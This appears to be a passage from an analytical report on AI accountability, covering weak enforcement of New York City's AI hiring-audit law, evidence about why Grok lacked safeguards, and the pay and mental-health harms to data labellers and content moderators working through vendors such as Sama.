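Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. If one gives the tool's score a weight of 40% and two interviewers 30% each, the law applies. If the other gives the score 30% and a recruiter's opinion 70%, the law doesn't apply, provided the score never overrules the recruiter. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it, and outsiders can't see the weights.

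Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have an audit but keep it private, or have posted it where applicants can't find it. Some employers might send the notices by email.

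The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers the law covered, which the 18 published audits don't show. Assuming all 18 employers were required to have an audit, the rate would be 90% if the law covered 20 employers and 9% if it covered 200. This problem is more serious than the one with scorecards of AI companies' disclosures, which at least start with a list of companies that made the promise.

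The employers' replies didn't resolve the question. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. Stopping might protect applicants from a biased tool, but outsiders can't distinguish it from ignoring the law.

The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would fall below 0.8, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

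The audits omitted about a fifth of the ratios because the group concerned made up less than 2% of the data. The city allows this because ratios based on a few people are unreliable, but most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had handled complaints poorly and had inaccurately reviewed whether employers complied.

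*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (RiskTemplate, 2026) reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, whereas the department had found one. The auditors could not be sure that all 17 were violations, because they faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. But the difference suggests that the department had missed problems it could have investigated.

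The department relied on complaints, but a rejected applicant who doesn't know that software ranked them has no reason to complain about it. The Comptroller's office explains in a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) that the department had trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. There has been little public sign of tougher enforcement since. The city doesn't appear to have announced any fines since the audit, and in August 2026 a legal review by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still cited the Comptroller's findings of significant gaps. The city has also passed Local Law 25 of 2026, which orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

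More inspections would help, but the department would still have to work out how much weight each employer gives its tool. A simpler rule would require every employer to declare whether it uses software to rank or screen applicants, however much weight it gives the results. The department could then investigate missing declarations much more easily.

### Evidence about motive

The Grok counts are strong evidence of what the system did, but they provide little evidence of why xAI let it happen. Some circumstances suggest commercial pressure. xAI had presented Grok as less restrained than its competitors. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images and other events could have drawn people to the site. X first responded by restricting the feature to paying customers. This meant X continued to sell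 the feature, but it also reduced the number of images and made users easier to identify.

Vergnolle concludes that Grok's safeguards were removed or never built for the sake of "speed, edginess, and market value". The evidence that safeguards were missing is stronger than the evidence for why. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small could reflect a race with competitors, Musk's dislike of restrictions or neglect. Le Monde has reported that French prosecutors suspect, but have not established, that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value.

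In New York, auditors described clients that had their hiring tools audited and then chose not to publish the results. These accounts are more informative than a missing audit report alone, which doesn't establish that an employer did anything wrong and so can't reveal a motive. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may have advised these clients against publishing, since a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue.

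Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad result to themselves. The law's highest fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more. If an employer thought it had a 2% chance of paying that fine, its expected penalty would be about $11,000. This is commercial self-interest, but an employer with no competitors would have the same reason.

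## Fieldwork among data workers

Tests of a finished AI system reveal almost nothing about the data workers who prepared its training data. These workers may outline pedestrians in street photos for a self-driving car or judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, and some of their decisions also serve as training data for automatic filters. Companies publish little about how they treat these workers, so most of the evidence comes from journalists, lawsuits and researchers who interview the workers.

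### From developer to vendor to worker

AI developers rarely employ data workers directly. *Kenya*, by the Dutch research organisation SOMO, describes how technology companies send the work through outsourcing firms and online platforms that hand out small tasks. In a typical outsourcing contract, the developer specifies the work and pays the outsourcing firm an agreed rate. The firm recruits the workers, sets their wages and provides any counselling.

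Sama, one of the best-known vendors, is based in San Francisco and markets itself as an ethical AI company. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on working conditions, reports that Sama has more than 3,000 workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda.

The general AI frameworks promise these workers little. The OECD's principles mention labour rights and responsible conduct towards suppliers, but set no wage and no limit on disturbing work. The clearest standard comes from the Partnership on AI, the industry-backed non-profit. Partnership on AI's *AI is powered by data enrichment workers* gives developers five guidelines:

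- pay at least the living wage for the worker's location
- run a small pilot before the main project
- choose workers whose skills suit the task
- write clear instructions and training materials
- give workers a way to ask questions, report problems and contest rejected work

A living wage is enough for workers and their dependants to live decently, and is often higher than the legal minimum. For projects that pay by the task, the Partnership on AI's guidelines advise against basing the rate on the median worker's time, since up to half the workers could end up earning less than the living wage. Suppose the living wage is $3 an hour and the median worker in the pilot needs three minutes per task. At 20 tasks an hour, the developer might pay 15 cents for each, but someone who needs four minutes would complete only 15 tasks and earn $2.25.

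These rules are specific enough for anyone with the payment records to check, but none of the five limits exposure to disturbing material. Fairwork's own principles do require vendors to warn applicants about violent content and to protect workers from the stress of seeing it repeatedly.

### Labelling abusive text for ChatGPT

In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, and used the labels to train a detector that would keep such text out of ChatGPT's answers. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four of the roughly three dozen workers.

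| | Dollars per hour | Share of the contract rate |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI agreed to pay Sama | 12.50 | 100% |
| Workers' take-home pay, according to TIME | 1.32 to 2.00 | 11% to 16% |
| Workers' take-home pay, according to Sama | 1.46 to 3.74 | 12% to 30% |

Sama said the $12.50 contract rate covered premises, benefits, team leaders and quality checks as well as wages. For comparison, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

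Because wages were such a small part of the price, OpenAI could have raised them cheaply. A junior labeller who exceeded every target took home up to $1.44 an hour. If OpenAI had given Sama enough to double that, the hourly rate it paid would have risen by about 12%, ignoring tax, or about $23,000 on contracts worth $200,000.

All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions after reading a graphic sexual scene. Three said they had to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. The workers were entitled to counselling, but said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to be productive. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups.

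OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, limited exposure to explicit content and let workers refuse tasks without penalty. In the reply that Perrigo quotes, OpenAI doesn't say whether it had checked any of this.

The payslips are strong evidence about wages, but four interviews are much weaker evidence about how many of the three dozen workers suffered psychological harm. The interviews are still enough to show that Sama's counselling did not help everyone who needed it.

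Sama ended the work in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. It said OpenAI's instructions for a separate image project had included illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Employees said their managers instead cited a TIME article about Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the labellers moved to projects without their monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work "was a way to provide for our families".

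### The Facebook moderators' case

Sama also moderated Facebook content from Nairobi between 2019 and March 2023. One former moderator sued Meta and Sama in 2022, and about 185 moderators later brought a larger claim over their dismissal and working conditions. Meta has argued that it can't be liable because it didn't employ the moderators, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Lawsuits in Kenya Seek to Hold Meta Accountable*.

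In December 2024 the moderators' lawyers filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi. Of the 185 claimants, 144 volunteered for assessment (Stockwell, 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*). Kanyanya diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or other mental health conditions, and classed 81% as having severe PTSD. PTSD can cause flashbacks, nightmares and constant alertness to danger. Many moderators were still in a precarious emotional state about a year after they stopped the work, according to an affidavit quoted in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety ex Facebook Nairobi staff describe the horrors*.

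*The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) reports from the court papers that moderators at first had 70 seconds to judge each item and later only 50. At 50 seconds per item, a moderator working an eight-hour shift without breaks would make 576 decisions.

Meta declined to comment on the medical reports because of the lawsuit. It said that its contracts with vendors set expectations about counselling, training and fair pay, and that moderators could choose to see graphic images blurred or in black and white.

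Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the moderators, said the work causes PTSD in "almost everyone" who does it. The medical reports can't support that claim, because people with severe symptoms have more reason than others to join a lawsuit and then to volunteer for an examination. The diagnoses also don't show how many of the claimants would have been ill without the job.

The reports do imply a minimum rate of severe PTSD for the whole workforce, but it depends on how many people worked there. About 117 people had severe PTSD (81% of 144). If all of them were among the 260 moderators Sama made redundant in 2023, the rate in that group was at least 45%. However, the claimants worked there at various times over four years. If 1,000 people worked in the office in that period, the minimum would be 12%.

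The case has moved slowly. *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reported that mediation collapsed in October 2023. In September 2024 Meta lost an appeal over whether the moderators could sue it in Kenya. TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* notes that the judges left the main dispute, about unfair dismissal, for trial.

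Reports of the amount at stake vary widely. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, August 2026) reports a suit by 30 people for the equivalent of about $28 million. Odongo gives the same sum for almost 190 people, so it is unclear whether the 30 have brought a separate claim. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the dispute was still unresolved in November 2026, when the campaign group The Oversight Lab again called for compensation and official investigations.

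### Why the surveys disagree

Two recent studies included moderators who had not necessarily sued. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of African moderators, most of whom had worked on TikTok or Meta content, and interviews with 15 of them. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) covers people who were still working as moderators in other regions.

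| Group | How they were recruited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 144 former Facebook moderators in Kenya | Volunteers from a lawsuit | 81% with severe PTSD, diagnosed by a psychiatrist |
| 134 current and former African moderators | Flyers in moderators' online groups | 55% with severe or moderate-to-severe distress |
| 166 working moderators, mostly in Asia and Latin America | Emails sent to contractors of a large technology company | About 26% with probable PTSD, from a questionnaire |

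The results measure different things, but recruitment probably explains part of the gap. A survey that reaches people through their employer misses those who became too ill to stay, while online groups may attract people with grievances. The 26% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for everyone who has done the job. Even so, it is far above the roughly 4% of people who develop PTSD after a potentially traumatic event, a figure Gauthier and colleagues cite from earlier research.

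Abdelkadir and colleagues found more distress among former TikTok moderators than among current ones. They interpret this as lasting harm from the job, but the most distressed moderators may have been the most likely to leave. Unemployment could also contribute, since former moderators who had found other work were less distressed than those who had not.

The researchers report severe or moderate-to-severe distress in 78% of Meta moderators and 47% of TikTok moderators. But the 47% matches their figure for former TikTok moderators alone, and their counts for current and former TikTok moderators together give 38%. All the Meta moderators surveyed had left the job, so 47% is the fairer figure to compare with 78%. After adjusting for factors such as exposure and employment, the researchers found no significant difference between the platforms.

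The interviews help explain why workers accept such jobs and then say little about them. Some had answered advertisements for "customer service" or "translation" and learned what the work involved only when training began. Many had moved to another country for the job, and the vendor let their work permits expire, which left them afraid of the police and unable to visit home. Secrecy agreements barred them from naming the platform, the location of the office or the kind of content they reviewed. Odongo reports that many moderators in the Kenyan case felt unable to tell a therapist what was causing their symptoms.

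Gauthier and colleagues also studied 45 people in the United States, some of them moderators and the others data labellers or technical support staff, to separate the effects of moderation from those of technology work in general. Trained interviewers found that the moderators were about eight times as likely as the others to have a current mood disorder, such as depression. The sample was small and nobody assigned people to jobs at random, but this comparison is better evidence that moderation itself does harm than a high rate of illness among moderators would be on its own.

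### What changed at Sama

Sama invited Fairwork to assess it in 2023. Sama met none of the standards at first, promised 24 changes and received a score of 5 out of 10. For the follow-up, Sama refused to allow access to its sites or a company-wide survey. Fairwork instead found 32 workers through unions, other contacts and a public call on social media, and gave Sama 3 out of 10 in 2025.

In 2023 Fairwork had given credit for promises, but in 2025 it counted only existing practices and promises that had produced results, so the lower score doesn't mean that conditions had worsened. Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 changes. For example, Sama had not made one-year contracts the default.

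Other changes were real. Sama had stopped using intrusive screen-monitoring software and matched contract lengths to project lengths. When Fairwork reported that compulsory meetings and wellness sessions could go unpaid, Sama changed its overtime policy to count them as working time. It also raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya, but by only 2%, to 30,805 shillings (about $238), and its calculation of a living wage left out the cost of feeding dependants.

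The workers Fairwork interviewed had a written right to organise, but it had little effect because they feared losing their next contract if they complained. "Freedom of speech is there on paper but not in practice," one said. These workers had volunteered and don't represent the whole workforce, but their accounts can help show whether a policy protects the people it is meant to.

### The people who rate Google's AI

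Data workers in rich countries can also have low pay and little security. In the United States, Google uses vendors' staff to rate answers from its search engine and its Gemini models. WIRED reported in September 2025 that one vendor, GlobalLogic, had dismissed more than 200 of these raters during a dispute over pay and conditions. Raters employed directly by GlobalLogic earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through a subcontractor earned $18 to $22 for the same work. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for the raters' working conditions.

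*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* presents a survey of data workers at a range of American companies by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which represents some of these raters, and the non-profit TechEquity. The median wage was $15 an hour. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Someone who is paid $15 an hour for 20 hours and waits another eight unpaid would average $10.71 an hour.

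Participation was voluntary and a union helped to run the survey, so dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to respond. The figures on unpaid waiting are still informative, because an advertised hourly wage doesn't account for that time.

Developers can improve conditions for data workers by changing what they require of vendors. Google's DeepMind helped the Partnership on AI develop its five guidelines and adopted them across the organisation, which shows that a leading developer found them workable. But the two organisations produced the account of this work together, and it describes procedures without comparing workers' pay before and after adoption.

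Companies can also drop such requirements, as Google did with its wider policy on suppliers' pay. In 2019 it told American suppliers to pay their staff at least $15 an hour. Reuters reported in April 2024 that Google had dropped the requirement, citing changes in federal labour rules. In October 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, had issued a rule that made a company more likely to count as a joint employer of a contractor's staff if it controlled their pay. A joint employer can be obliged to bargain with the staff's union, so setting a minimum wage for suppliers' staff could have increased Google's legal obligations. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2024, the month before Reuters's report.

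### How much does price competition explain?

Vendors say buyers push prices too low. Partnership on AI's *Responsible Sourcing Across the Data Supply Line* quotes one vendor who wished buyers would "have realistic expectations when they set the price". Clients can also leave easily. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried and failed to keep the Meta contract. Countries compete for these contracts too, and Gathimba's *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (2026) argues that Kenya's government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs.

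This establishes that vendors depend on their clients, but competition between vendors may not be the reason wages are low. A vendor without rivals could also pay the usual local wage and keep the rest of the client's payment. Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, defended the company's wages by saying that paying much more would "distort local labor markets", according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta Sama lawsuit re poor working conditions human trafficking Kenya*. The wages on the OpenAI project fit this explanation. They were close to a receptionist's minimum wage, although OpenAI was paying Sama several times as much.

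Vendors' bids and payrolls would help separate the two explanations. If price competition drives conditions, wages and counselling should be worse on contracts that attracted more bidders, even for the same work in the same city. If the conditions are those of ordinary outsourcing, labellers should earn about as much as call-centre staff with similar qualifications, however many vendors bid. It would also help to see whether vendors voluntarily raise wages when a developer raises its rate. A vendor that had cut pay only to win the contract might pass on some of the increase, but one that pays the local rate would have no reason to.

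Neither explanation accounts for all the harm. Gauthier and colleagues' comparison suggests that moderation is more damaging than other technology jobs. Google's withdrawal of its wage rule suggests that developers may also have a legal reason to avoid involvement in how vendors treat workers. If Kenya's courts hold Meta responsible for moderators it didn't employ, other companies will have more reason to check their vendors' treatment of workers. If conditions then improve while vendors compete as hard as before, that would suggest the lack of legal responsibility mattered more than price.
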